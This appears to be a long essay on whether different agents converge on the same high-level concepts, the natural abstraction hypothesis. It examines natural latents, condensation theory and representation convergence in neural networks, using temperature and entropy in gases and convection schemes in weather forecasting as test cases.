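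Natural latents become common when many parts of the world carry the same information. One roll of a loaded die gives little information about how the die is loaded, but 500 rolls give a lot, so Wentworth and Lorell treat the first and second halves of 1,000 rolls as the two observables. Their standard physical example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which can be estimated from any sizeable chunk of the gas.

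### What happens when the agent changes

The theorem can still apply when an agent's predictions change, as they usually do when its capability or data improve. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about X₁ and X₂, so Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else. The proof works even if Bob's probabilities for X₁ and X₂ differ from Alice's, as long as he is still certain that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

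In the earlier example, the world's rule scrambles every bit except one, which it flips at each tick. Suppose the rule is reversible, and let X₁ be the state now and X₂ the state a million ticks later. The scrambled bits look like noise to an agent that can't run the rule, so its natural latent is the regular bit. For an agent that can run the rule, each state determines the other, so the natural latent is the whole microstate. The extra computing power has only refined the natural latent. The regular bit is still redundant, so any model that fully connects the two states must contain it.

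New knowledge can also destroy the redundancy. If Carol learns that someone swapped the coin between the batches, no single bias underlies both, and "the bias of the coin" no longer means anything definite. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gives a formal account of how concepts split and merge as experience grows, points out that high-level concepts have repeatedly changed their boundaries in the history of inquiry. The theorem protects concepts only where the old model was right about the two observables, so it is consistent with any of those changes that came from discovering that a supposed regularity was false.

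The agents must also divide the world into the same parts. Suppose there are four bits, where bit 1 always equals bit 2 and bit 3 always equals bit 4. If Alice treats bits 1, 2 and 3 as one observable and bit 4 as the other, her natural latent is the shared value of bits 3 and 4. If Bob treats bits 1, 3 and 4 as one observable and bit 2 as the other, his is the shared value of bits 1 and 2. Both latents are exactly natural, but neither reveals anything about the other. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume a shared division. This is a substantial assumption when an agent has new sensors or a new purpose, because it may well care about different parts of the world.

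Full mediation is the hardest assumption for a bounded agent to satisfy. The agent with four situations and four outcomes shows why. If X₁ is the situation and X₂ is the outcome, the old concept "low or high" is redundant because either variable determines it. But when the agent had only three labels, its middle label covered two situations and left one bit of dependence between situation and outcome. That label came up half the time, so the average mediation error was half a bit. The agent's average uncertainty about "low or high" was also half a bit, the most the inequality allows. With four labels, the mediation error fell to zero and the old concept was available again.

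The theorem is therefore most useful for agents that grow until they can explain a connection completely. It doesn't guarantee that an old concept will survive in an agent that is short of memory. It also gives no guarantee for an agent whose purpose requires it to explain only part of the connection, because that agent may leave out the part that carried the old concept.

### Computable from the new model, but still in use?

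The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but not that it is quick to compute. However, the theorem's conditions suggest a fast method for many agents. Bob can use his latent to generate an imaginary observation of X₂, then apply Alice's function f₂ to it. Every X₂ that is possible given his latent leads to the same value of f₂, so one sample is enough. If Bob can quickly generate predictions from his model and f₂ is easy to apply, he can quickly recover Alice's concept. Irreducibility prevents this only when it also prevents Bob from using his own model to predict.

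The theorem doesn't show that Bob will use the concept, but Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that he will. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to store the smallest mediating latent, which is the natural latent if one exists. A system that must keep working when any single input fails should tend to track whatever information is redundant. Both reasons are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell offer them as intuitions, not proofs. The theorem therefore rules out re-carving under its conditions but leaves retirement possible, which may be what happened to gliders in Finzi and colleagues' unrolling network.

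### Harwood's objections

*Abstractions are not Natural* appeared a year before the theorem, and Harwood's objections mostly concern which concepts agents use. Besides the shortage of memory in his pixel game, he lists three differences that can give two agents different abstractions:

- *Senses.* An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", although an otherwise identical agent with a colour camera will.
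- *Surroundings.* Someone who has always lived on an isolated island has no concept of a laptop.
- *Goals.* The pixel game rewards a black top half and a white bottom half, so its player divides the grid into halves. An agent that instead scores for white pixels on the rim and black ones in the inner four-by-four square will divide it into rim and middle.

Harwood argues that if the hypothesis applies only to agents that are alike in all these ways, it comes close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", under which agents that are the same in every respect have the same abstractions. He also suspects that, for any proposed abstraction, he could design a system that lacks it.

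In his reply, Wentworth accepts that agents need roughly the same environment, but denies that they need the same senses. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. Another commenter mentions deaf-blind people, who learn the concepts that others acquire through sight and hearing. These examples support the view that agents add concepts as their capabilities grow. They are a weaker answer to the objection about goals, because the people who studied radio waves wanted general knowledge of the world.

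A third commenter argues that goals can be part of the environment. If both of Harwood's agents play on the same board, the agent that cares about halves has to learn "rim" and "middle" to predict what its rival will do. The commenter also distinguishes the metre from distance, since other cultures used cubits or yards instead, but all of them measure distance.

The theorem helps to separate these claims. At the start of Harwood's game, the pixels are random and independent, so a latent has no connection to explain, and neither way of dividing the grid corresponds to a natural latent. Now suppose an observer sees only finished boards, some left by one agent and some by the other. The agent that cares about halves leaves both top corners black, and its rival leaves both white. The player's identity can be worked out from either corner and explains why the corners match, so it is an exact natural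 latent over the two corners. Any observer that fully explains the match must be able to compute who played, whatever the observer's goals are. But an observer with no interest in the corners can ignore who played, as Harwood would expect.

Harwood suggests a version of the hypothesis that fits this result, in which an objective set of abstractions could exist without most agents converging on it. Proving convergence would also require showing that those abstractions were the most useful. Wentworth and Lorell have supplied a good part of the argument that such a set exists. Showing that its abstractions are the most useful would need a theorem about agents that succeed at their goals. Harwood sketches a possible one, that an agent can't do well unless its goals can be stated in terms of the natural abstractions.

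### Condensation: agreement about many concepts at once

People explain the world with many latents that build on one another. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) deals with whole systems of such latents. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The system is judged only by the total length of the notebooks fetched, and shorter is better.

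Suppose the answer to question 1 consists of the random bits *a* and *b*, and the answer to question 2 consists of *a* and *c*. The best library has three notebooks, one for each bit. The notebook containing *a* has the tags for both questions, and the other two each have the tag for one question. Answering either question then takes two bits and answering both takes three, the fewest possible. If a single notebook held all three bits, even one question would take three, and if two notebooks both contained *a*, answering both questions would take four. To answer various sets of questions with as few bits as possible, the librarian must therefore store what the answers share separately.

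Eisenstat calls a library a *perfect condensation* if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches as little information as possible, counting only what each notebook adds to the more general ones fetched with it. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains that any two perfect condensations contain matching bundles of notebooks that can be computed from each other. The bundle for a set of questions consists of the notebook tagged with exactly those questions and every notebook whose tags include all of those questions plus others. Wentworth and Lorell's result that two natural latents determine each other is the special case in which one notebook holds everything the answers share. Another theorem covers libraries that are approximately perfect, but its guarantees weaken the further a library is from perfect.

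*Elementary condensation* (2026) summarizes the theory as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts a body of data contains. This is fair when a good condensation exists, but, as Demski notes, sometimes there isn't even an approximate one. Suppose the answers to three questions are a random bit *x*, a second random bit *y*, and whether the two are equal. Any two of these answers are independent, but together they determine the third. In a perfect condensation, each notebook's contents must be recoverable from any one of the answers it helps with. Here no two answers share any information, so each would need its own notebook, and the three questions together would require three bits although the answers contain only two. The librarian could store any two answers and derive the third, but the three ways of doing this are equally good. The three summaries of Rule 105 ("first cell",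 "second cell" and "equal or not") are related in the same way, so condensation doesn't single out one of them either.

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a milder failure. A random walker moves one step left or right at each tick. An agent summarises the path by recording the walker's position at some time near the middle, then at a time near the middle of each half, and so on. Another agent does the same with different times. Both summaries capture the structure of the path, because what happens before a recorded time is independent of what happens after it, given the position at that time. But no record in one summary matches a single record in the other. Eisenstat expects that a few records from one will approximately determine each record in the other. An agent that switched from the first summary to the second would keep most of the old information, but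 could not replace each old concept with a single new one.

Condensation also ignores computing time, as Demski points out. The clerk can spend as long as necessary working out an answer from the notebooks. This is a serious omission for embedded agents in an irreducible world, because two libraries that score equally on retrieval might take very different amounts of computation to use.

### Do trained networks converge?

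The theorems do not show how often real learners satisfy their conditions. Wentworth and Lorell cite trained neural networks as evidence that learners usually converge. Their evidence includes the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text.

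The original test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A network represents each item as a list of numbers, so one can measure how close any two items are. One measure of similarity between networks takes each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision network and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language network, and counts how many items they share. Another, CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among all the items at once. On both measures, more capable language models were more similar to vision models.

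Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways larger networks can look more alike by chance. A network that uses more numbers per item gets a higher CKA score, even against an unrelated network. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the similarity above a level that shuffled data rarely reached.

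Gröger and colleagues retested 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. These figures show how steadily similarity rises with capability, not how similar the networks are. As capability rose, the networks' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. The team therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

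*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once, because the local measure depended only on which items were related, while the global ones also depended on distances. The paper introduces a global measure that does not compare distances. For each network, it finds the set of 1,023 links that connects all 1,024 items with the smallest total length (the *minimum spanning tree*), then counts the links that two networks share. After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs shared significantly more links than unrelated networks would, and the overlap generally rose with capability.

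This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. It is therefore not surprising that the two measures ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.968.

You et al. report more informative results on distance. They put the lengths in both networks on a common scale, then reduced the credit for each shared neighbour or link according to how much the networks disagreed about its length.

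| Disagreement that cuts the credit to about a third | Local agreement that remains | Global agreement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2.7 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| About 10 per cent | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| About 1 per cent | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, since a stricter standard can only lower the score. But the tendency for more capable networks to agree more also weakened as the standard rose, which strictness alone does not explain. The networks seem to be converging on which items are related, and much less on the exact distances between them. If agents form concepts by grouping items within a certain distance of one another, two networks that agree in this way could recognise the same typical cases and still draw the boundaries in different places.

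Sample size also matters. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the comparison with collections of up to 15 million items. In some cases, an image network and a language network chose the same neighbour among 1,024 items, but each found a better, different match in a larger collection. In other cases, they still agreed. With only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a church may be the only other church, so networks can agree on it without sharing any finer distinctions.

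These corrections don't address the objection that the networks learned from similar data. Shuffling the captions removes every connection between images and text, including any that came from overlapping training sets, so the corrected score can't distinguish convergence caused by shared data from convergence caused by a shared world. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work, including a 2025 study by Raugel and colleagues, lists the training data among the causes of convergence. Some of the vision networks, such as those in the DINOv2 family, learned from images without captions, so they can't have copied the connection from text. But people chose what to photograph as well as what to write about, so a network trained on either partly reflects their interests.

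A better test would use learners with different senses and goals, and data that people had not selected. Until someone runs it, the results fit Harwood's explanation that the systems converge because they are alike about as well as they fit Wentworth's.

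## A gas in a box: are temperature and entropy features of the world?

A gas is a cleaner test of convergence than trained networks are, because physicists know its laws and can calculate what an agent would learn from measuring any part of it.

### Why any agent would find temperature

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent, and a short calculation shows how well it fits. In a simple gas such as argon, temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the atoms. An estimate of this average from *N* atoms has a typical error of √(2/(3*N*)) as a fraction of the temperature. With one atom, the error is 82 per cent. A cubic micrometre of argon at room temperature and atmospheric pressure contains about 24 million atoms, which give the temperature to within about 0.05 degrees. A cubic millimetre gives it to within two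 millionths of a degree. Samples of these sizes from opposite ends of the box therefore give almost exactly the same temperature. Once an agent knows the temperature and pressure, the atoms in one sample are of practically no further help in predicting those in the other.

Which variables the samples share depends on how the gas is connected to its surroundings. Wentworth and Lorell point out that for an isolated gas the energy alone is enough. If the gas can also expand, exchange heat and leak, an agent needs two of temperature, pressure and density, and can calculate the third from the gas law. Two gases separated by a sliding piston share a pressure but may have different temperatures. If they exchange heat through a fixed wall, they share a temperature but may have different pressures.

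Wentworth and Lorell say that when the gas freezes, temperature and pressure presumably stop being a natural latent, and the position and orientation of the solid become one instead. But a solid in equilibrium has the same temperature throughout, so its temperature can still be estimated from any sizeable piece. A summary that explains everything the pieces share must therefore include temperature alongside position and orientation.

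### The entropy of mixing

Entropy is harder to attribute to the gas itself. In the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, *k* is a constant of nature and *W* is the number of microstates that fit a macro-level description, so we can calculate the entropy only after specifying that description.

In the 1870s, the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs found that mixing two different gases increases entropy by the same amount however similar the gases are. Suppose a partition divides a box into equal halves, with one mole of one gas on the left and one mole of another on the right, at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, each gas spreads into twice the volume. Every molecule then has twice as many places to be, which adds R ln 2 to the entropy of each mole (R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole). The total increase is 2R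 ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin. If both halves contain the same gas, the increase is zero.

Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, traces the jump in the entropy of mixing to what people mean by restoring the original state. For two different gases, this means returning every molecule to the side it came from, but for a single gas it only requires putting the partition back, because the macroscopic description doesn't specify which molecule was where.

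For his main example, he imagines chemists discovering that argon is a mixture of two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically except that A2 can pass through a rare substance called Whifnium and A1 can't. Before the discovery, the chemists correctly predict all their measurements by assigning zero entropy to the mixing of argon with argon. Afterwards, they can put a mole of pure A1 on one side of a Whifnium piston and a mole of pure A2 on the other. A2 passes through the piston while A1 pushes it along, which delivers RT ln 2 of work, or about 1,730 joules at 300 kelvin. A second piston, made of a substance that only A1 can pass through, gets the same amount from A2. The total is about 3,460 joules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person five metres. It equals the temperature times the 11.5 joules per kelvin of entropy that the chemists can now assign to the mixing.

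The energy comes from heat in the surroundings. An observer who doesn't know about A1 and A2 finds the argon's temperature, pressure and energy unchanged, so heat seems to have turned entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. An observer who does know about them finds that the argon's entropy has risen by exactly as much as the surroundings' entropy has fallen.

Jaynes concludes that entropy is defined relative to a chosen set of macro-level variables, so two experimenters who choose different variables can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong. His version of the second law is that nobody can reliably lower the entropy by manipulating the variables in the chosen set. McGlynn (2025) restates the argument for physics teachers and thinks the field has largely forgotten it.

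In this example the chemists' summary undergoes a refinement. Anyone who knows the amounts of A1 and A2 can add them to get the amount of argon, and from that the old entropy. Jaynes himself notes that the chemists may keep their old variables and will still be right about every experiment without the new pistons. The discovery also leaves temperature alone, for a reason that goes back to its definition. Physicists define 1/T as the rate at which a system's entropy rises as it gains energy:

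1/T = ∂S/∂E

The new term in the entropy depends on the amount and location of each gas but not on the energy, so it drops out of the derivative and both observers get the same *T*.

Jaynes suggests that such discoveries could go on forever, since A2 might itself turn out to be two gases. With settled physics this can't happen in quite the way he describes, because the agent would already know every kind of argon. But it might still lack the pistons to handle A1 and A2 separately, and until it has them it can't get any work from knowing about the two gases. New tools could therefore keep making new variables worth tracking long after all the laws of physics were known.

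### Detail that comes back

In 1950 the physicist Erwin Hahn showed that ordinary laboratory equipment can sometimes recover detail that a macro-level description omits. He worked with liquids containing hydrogen, whose nuclei act as tiny magnets and turn in a magnetic field. His *spin-echo* experiment has four steps.

1. A pulse lines up the nuclei, which gives the liquid a measurable magnetisation.
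2. The field is slightly stronger in some places than in others, so the nuclei turn at different speeds. Their directions spread out, and the magnetisation fades to almost nothing.
3. After a time τ, another pulse reflects all the directions about a fixed axis, so that a nucleus at angle θ is now at −θ.
4. The nuclei keep turning as before. After a further time τ they line up again, and the magnetisation returns.

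Lavis (2004), in *The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered*, simulated this with 500 magnets turning at 0.75 to 1.25 radians per unit of time. After 100 units, the slowest possible magnet has turned through 75 radians and the fastest through 125. The reflection puts them at −75 and −125, and after another 100 units both are back at zero. The experimenter doesn't need to know any magnet's speed, because the same pulse works for all of them.

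An agent that records only the magnetisation can't predict the echo. A liquid whose nuclei have just spread out and a liquid whose nuclei never lined up both have a magnetisation near zero, but the reflecting pulse produces an echo only in the first. In 1959 the physicist John Blatt used the experiment to argue against basing statistical mechanics on coarse-graining, because the method assumes that fine detail is out of reach. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) recounts how Ridderbos and Redhead extended the attack in 1998 by calculating that the coarse-grained entropy is still at its maximum when the echo arrives, which would make the echo a miracle. They preferred to define equilibrium by the exact, fine-grained state, a choice that *The Five Problems of Irreversibility* (2020) also discusses.

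Lavis replied that the miracle was a product of their calculation. If one follows the exact distribution of directions and coarse-grains it afresh at each moment, the entropy rises as the directions spread and falls as they realign. That removes the miracle but leaves an isolated system whose entropy falls. One can accept this as a rare exception produced by clever preparation, but *Information in statistical physics* takes any such fall as a sign that someone chose the wrong variables, because information is flowing back from the ones they discarded. Anastopoulos and Savvidou (2010), in *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes*, chose better macro-level variables, which include how the nuclei's directions are related to the positions of the molecules. With these variables, the entropy stays constant while the directions spread and realign, and rises only through genuine dissipation.

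This repair is also a refinement, because an agent that knows the magnetisation of every small region can add up the regions to get the total. The concept of the liquid's temperature also survives the repair, although it never helped predict the echo. Some detail really is lost, because the nuclei also disturb one another and the pulse doesn't undo this, so real echoes are weaker than the original signal.

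An ordinary gas hides detail in a similar way. Suppose half a mole of argon at 250 kelvin and half a mole at 350 exchange heat through a wall until both reach 300. The entropy rises by about 0.18 joules per kelvin, or roughly 2 × 10²² bits. The laws of motion are reversible, so that information remains in subtle correlations among the atoms. An agent with unlimited computing could find some correlations between the two sides, and the temperature would then no longer account for all the information they share. But the agent could still determine the temperature from either side alone, so by the natural latent theorem it could also compute the temperature from any summary that did account for all the shared information.

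### What the dynamics permit

The spin echo shows that an agent can choose its variables badly, so the choice is not entirely free. *What Is a Macrostate?*, by Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore, uses this to reply to Jaynes. They start by mocking the idea that entropy measures only ignorance, since an ice cube would then melt when somebody became ignorant enough of it. This works against that crude view but not against the argument about argon, in which entropy depends on the variables an experimenter uses but the heat flows are the same for everyone.

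Shalizi and Moore propose that an agent start with the variables it can observe and wants to predict, then check whether their present values predict their future as well as their whole history does. The position of a moving ball fails this test, because the last two positions predict better than the last one, but position and velocity together pass. Similarly, predicting how a piece of iron will respond to a magnetic field requires knowing which fields it has been in before, unless the description includes its present magnetisation. When the test fails, the agent adds variables, and it drops any distinctions that turn out not to matter. The smallest summary that passes is unique and consists of the causal states of the observations. Shalizi and Moore therefore call macrostates both subjective and objective, because the agent picks the starting variables and the dynamics determine everything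 after that.

*Information in statistical physics* gives a physical reason why some variables obey laws of their own. The effects of the discarded variables' past values must fade much faster than the retained variables change. In a thin gas, for example, a collision ends long before either molecule collides again, so the density of molecules at each position and velocity obeys its own law. Whether the two time scales are far enough apart depends on the forces and the conditions, not on the observer.

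Shalizi and Moore's figures for a cubic centimetre of argon show how much an agent gains from a good choice of variables. Recording the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of that information still helps with prediction a nanosecond later. If the temperature, pressure and number of atoms are fixed, the only macroscopic variable left to track is a small fluctuation in the energy. Recording it takes 33.3 bits, and 87 per cent of that information still helps with prediction a millisecond later. But for someone who checks a litre of gas once a year, last year's reading of these fluctuations doesn't help with prediction, so it makes sense to stop tracking them.

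The proposal also explains how several levels of description can be right at once, because, in Shalizi and Moore's phrase, "Nature has no preferred questions". A map of the air's density and energy at every point in a room refines the thermodynamic description, which gives only the totals. Each description predicts its own variables well, but someone who wants only the totals doesn't need the map's extra detail.

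That phrase also limits their reply, which constrains only an agent that has already chosen what to predict. Two agents that start with different observables may end up with different macrostates. Shalizi and Moore add that, as far as they know, nobody can explain why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, including systems made of completely different things.

The formula for 1/T may give part of the answer. When two bodies exchange energy, their total entropy can rise until 1/T is the same for both. This holds for a gas, a crystal or the light inside an oven, because they can all exchange energy. An agent that deals with many kinds of bodies in contact will therefore keep encountering temperature, whatever questions it started with.

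### Cell sizes and singular limits

Some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis doubt that observer-independent summaries exist even for the gas. To count the microstates of a classical gas, someone has to divide the continuous range of positions and velocities into cells, and classical mechanics doesn't fix their size. The exact entropy, computed without any coarse-graining, never changes, so entropy grows only in a coarse description that somebody has chosen. Temperature also has no single microscopic basis, since it amounts to something different in a gas of atoms than in light.

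The worry about cell size is the weakest of these. Halving the volume of the cell for each atom adds the same 5.76 joules per kelvin to every macrostate of a mole of gas, so it changes neither the differences in entropy nor the slope that defines temperature. Quantum mechanics also supplies a natural cell size, set by Planck's constant, so an agent with settled physics doesn't have to choose one. The lack of a common microscopic basis isn't a problem either if what matters is how bodies exchange energy. The critics are right that entropy grows only relative to a choice of variables, which is Jaynes's point again, but the dynamics rule out most of the choices.

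A different argument concerns how theories at different scales are related. Physicists often treat one theory as the limit of another, as ray optics is the limit of wave optics when the wavelength shrinks to zero. The philosopher Robert Batterman has stressed that many such limits are *singular*, meaning that what happens close to the limit doesn't smoothly approach what happens at it. For example, light reflected inside a cup gathers along a bright curve. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness there, while wave optics predicts finite brightness and fringes that get finer as the wavelength shrinks. If the concepts that work at different scales are related only by singular limits, an agent's concepts at one scale may not carry over to the next, and there may be no single set of concepts for all agents to converge on.

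This is a good reason not to expect one seamless vocabulary for the whole of physics, but a weaker reason to expect re-carving. An agent can add the fringes to its description and, away from the bright curve, still derive the rays from the waves. Temperature breaks down only gradually as a sample shrinks. The error in reading it is 0.05 degrees for a cube of argon a micrometre across and about 50 degrees for a cube a hundred times narrower, which holds only some 24 atoms. The argument applies more strongly to the border between solid and liquid, because that border is perfectly sharp only in an infinite sample. Someone who works with clusters of a few dozen atoms may have good reason to draw it elsewhere, or not to draw it.

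### When an agent would drop temperature

In some crystals, the nuclei exchange energy with one another much faster than with the rest of the crystal, so they can have their own temperature for several minutes. An agent that measures the crystal on this time scale needs two temperatures to describe it. One is still the temperature that an ordinary thermometer touching the crystal would show, so adding the other refines the original description.

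An agent has to replace one high-level concept with another only if its purpose changes and it is severely short of memory. Suppose an agent can store only one number about each of two gases separated by a wall. To predict which way heat will flow through a fixed wall, it should store each gas's temperature. To predict which way a sliding wall will move, it should store each gas's pressure. Neither number can be computed from the other, since argon at 300 kelvin and argon at 600 kelvin can have the same pressure, and argon at one temperature can have any number of pressures. An agent that switches from the first task to the second therefore has to replace temperature with pressure. But its memory would have to be very small, since a few dozen bits are enough to store both numbers more precisely than most instruments can measure them.

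## Weather forecasting: known equations and changing summaries of what cannot be computed

Two or three numbers describe a gas at rest in a box. The atmosphere is always moving, and water keeps evaporating and condensing in it, but physicists have known its basic equations since the nineteenth century. When the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began forecasting in 1979, it treated the air as a compressible fluid that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations (Newton's laws for a moving fluid) and the laws of heat. Its physical model still solves those equations. The other formulas used with them have changed many times, but not because of any new basic physics.

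### How far away a full simulation is

Capturing the smallest turbulent motions in the atmosphere requires a resolution of millimetres to centimetres, according to *Machine Learning Parameterization of the Multi-scale Kain-Fritsch (MSKF) Convection Scheme* (2023). The lowest 10 kilometres of the atmosphere have a volume of about 5 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres, or 5 × 10²⁷ cells of one cubic millimetre. ECMWF's largest research runs, with grid points 0.7 km apart, handle about 1.4 × 10¹² values at a time.

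Halving a grid's horizontal spacing gives four times as many cells and requires time steps about half as long, so the amount of computation rises about eightfold. In practice the increase can be slightly smaller. ECMWF recommends steps of 60 minutes on a 125 km grid and 10 minutes on a 16 km grid, so the steps become six times shorter while the grid becomes nearly eight times finer.

The grid spacing of ECMWF's main forecast fell from 208 km in 1979 to 25 km in 2006 and 16 km in January 2010. It reached 9 km in March 2016 (Hólm, Forbes and colleagues, 2016, *New model cycle brings higher resolution*). The centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, reached 9 km in June 2023 (Lang, Schepers and Rodwell, *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions*). ECMWF also runs a daily global forecast at 4.4 km.

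This is one halving about every eight years. Going from 9 km to one millimetre would take another 23 halvings, or about 185 years at the same pace, and would multiply the computation required by about 7 × 10²⁰ even without extra vertical layers. Nobody could measure the starting state of all those cells either.

### One convection scheme, step by step

On a 9 km grid, each cell has one temperature, one humidity and one wind, although the rising air in a thundercloud may be only a kilometre or so wide. A *parameterisation* is a formula that uses the cell averages to estimate the combined effect of everything too small for the grid. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes the parameterisation for convection, the rising of warm, moist air. This formula works on one vertical column of cells at a time.

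1. *Look for a cloud.* The model lifts an imaginary parcel of air, slightly warmer and moister than its surroundings, and mixes in outside air as it rises. The cloud's base is where the parcel's vapour condenses, and its top is where the parcel stops rising.
2. *Choose a type.* If the pressure falls by more than 200 hectopascals from base to top (about a fifth of the pressure at sea level), the cloud is deep. Otherwise it is shallow. A third type covers clouds that start in moist layers higher up.
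3. *Replace all the clouds in the column with two plumes, one rising and one sinking.* The rising plume draws in outside air at a rate proportional to 1.3 minus the relative humidity, so it takes in twice as much at 50 per cent humidity as at 90 per cent. The sinking plume starts with 30 per cent of the flow that the rising plume has at the cloud's base.
4. *Set the strength.* Warm, moist air beneath colder air holds energy that convection can release. For a deep cloud, the model chooses a flow that would use up the surplus energy over a time τ, which is roughly how long air takes to rise through the cloud. For a cloud 10 km deep with an average updraught of 5 metres per second, that is about 33 minutes.
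5. *Update the cells.* The model adds the heat, moisture and momentum that the plumes carry to the averages at each level, and works out the rain.

The cell averages are like the block labels in a cellular automaton, and the parameterisation is part of the rule that predicts the next labels. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted only exact rules, but the weather model's rule can't be exact because two columns with the same averages may contain different storms.

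Other modellers summarise the same storms differently. ECMWF's *Convection II*, a training lecture, lists a 1974 scheme that represents a whole range of clouds, and a 1986 scheme that adjusts the air column directly instead of following plumes. *Cumulus parameterization controls simulated rainfall more than microphysics* (2026) compares combinations of schemes over the Western Himalaya at 9 km resolution, and finds that the convection scheme affects simulated rainfall more than the formulas for droplets and ice do, except when rainfall is heavy.

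### Revisions that had nothing to do with the grid

Many changes to the convection scheme came while the grid stayed the same. In late 2007, ECMWF introduced new convection formulas on its existing 25 km grid, and its forecasts improved greatly for the Madden–Julian oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical rain that travels eastwards. The older formulas had tied the plume's intake of air to the large-scale inflow of moisture, which suppressed natural variation in the tropics. In 2021, ECMWF brought moisture inflow back, this time to calculate the plume's strength, because the model was underestimating extreme rainfall and its storm systems were not travelling properly.

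These revisions kept the cell averages and changed only the rule for predicting them. The latest one also moved the boundary between two of the model's concepts, *convective* rain, which comes from the imaginary plumes, and *large-scale* rain, which comes from clouds that the grid represents. Since the convection scheme works only vertically, convective rain used to fall in the column where it formed and could not drift inland from the sea. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025), in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, describe a version that transfers much of this rain to the cloud scheme, where the wind can carry it. ECMWF put it into operation on 12 May 2026. In tests, errors in total rainfall and in wind near the ground fell by 1 to 2 per cent, but errors in tropical temperatures near the ground rose by about as much.

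Nobody can recover the old "convective rain" from the new figures for the two kinds, so the change is a re-carving. Total rainfall kept its meaning throughout.

### Revisions that came with a finer grid

The split between the two kinds of rain also depends on cell size. A model counts rain from the same 5 km storm as convective on a coarse grid and large-scale on a very fine one. The *grey zone* is the range of cell sizes in between, where the grid computes part of the storm. Traditional schemes assume that plumes fill only a small part of each cell, so that the cell's average describes the air around them. That assumption fails when one storm fills most of a cell, and the scheme may also count motion that the grid already computes.

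Modellers of regional weather began working on schemes that adapt to the grid about two decades ago, according to *Recent progress and review of issues related to Physics Dynamics Coupling* (2016), which singles out spacings of 1 to 10 km as the difficult range. ECMWF's scheme multiplies the time τ by a factor that depends on the grid spacing *d* in kilometres:

α = 1 + 1.6 × d/125, when d is at least 8

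α = 1 + (ln(8/d))², when d is below 8

A larger α gives weaker plumes. ECMWF uses a similar formula for *gravity waves*, ripples in the air that form around storms and fronts, travel upwards and slow high-altitude winds. The table shows the results of both formulas.

| Grid spacing | α for convection | Strength of the gravity-wave scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 125 km | 2.60 | 100% |
| 25 km | 1.32 | 98% |
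| 9 km | 1.12 | 70% |
| 4.4 km | 1.36 | 35% |
| 1 km | 5.32 | 0% |

The gravity-wave scheme contributes less as the grid resolves more of the waves directly. The convection scheme instead acts faster at first as the cells shrink, then weakens, because below 8 km the model begins to produce storms on the grid itself. The German weather service found the formula for cells smaller than 8 km through trials over Europe, so it may not suit other climates as well.

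Some forecasters switch the scheme off. *Two-fluid single-column modelling of Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (2021) notes that the fine-grid regional models of the British and German weather services do better in the grey zone without the scheme, but make their clouds too large and too far apart. Deep convection isn't properly resolved until the grid spacing is well below 1 km, and even then the turbulence inside the clouds still needs its own formulas.

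When forecasters switch off the convection scheme, the model no longer uses the scheme's imaginary plumes, much as the unrolling network in the Rule 54 experiment had no need for gliders. Anyone can still find updraughts in the model's output. But the Rule 54 network could reach the basic rule, whereas a weather model that drops one summary comes to depend on others at a smaller scale. As long as computers keep improving, forecasters will have a reason to revise some of these summaries, at least until their models reach the millimetre scale.

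### Forecasts from networks trained on past weather

Instead of solving the equations, machine-learned models learn to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, usually 6 to 24, from its present state, and repeat the step for longer forecasts. Most train on about 40 years of *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. ECMWF (2025) began running its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physical model on 25 February 2025, and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July. Second versions of AIFS and its ensemble went live in May 2026.

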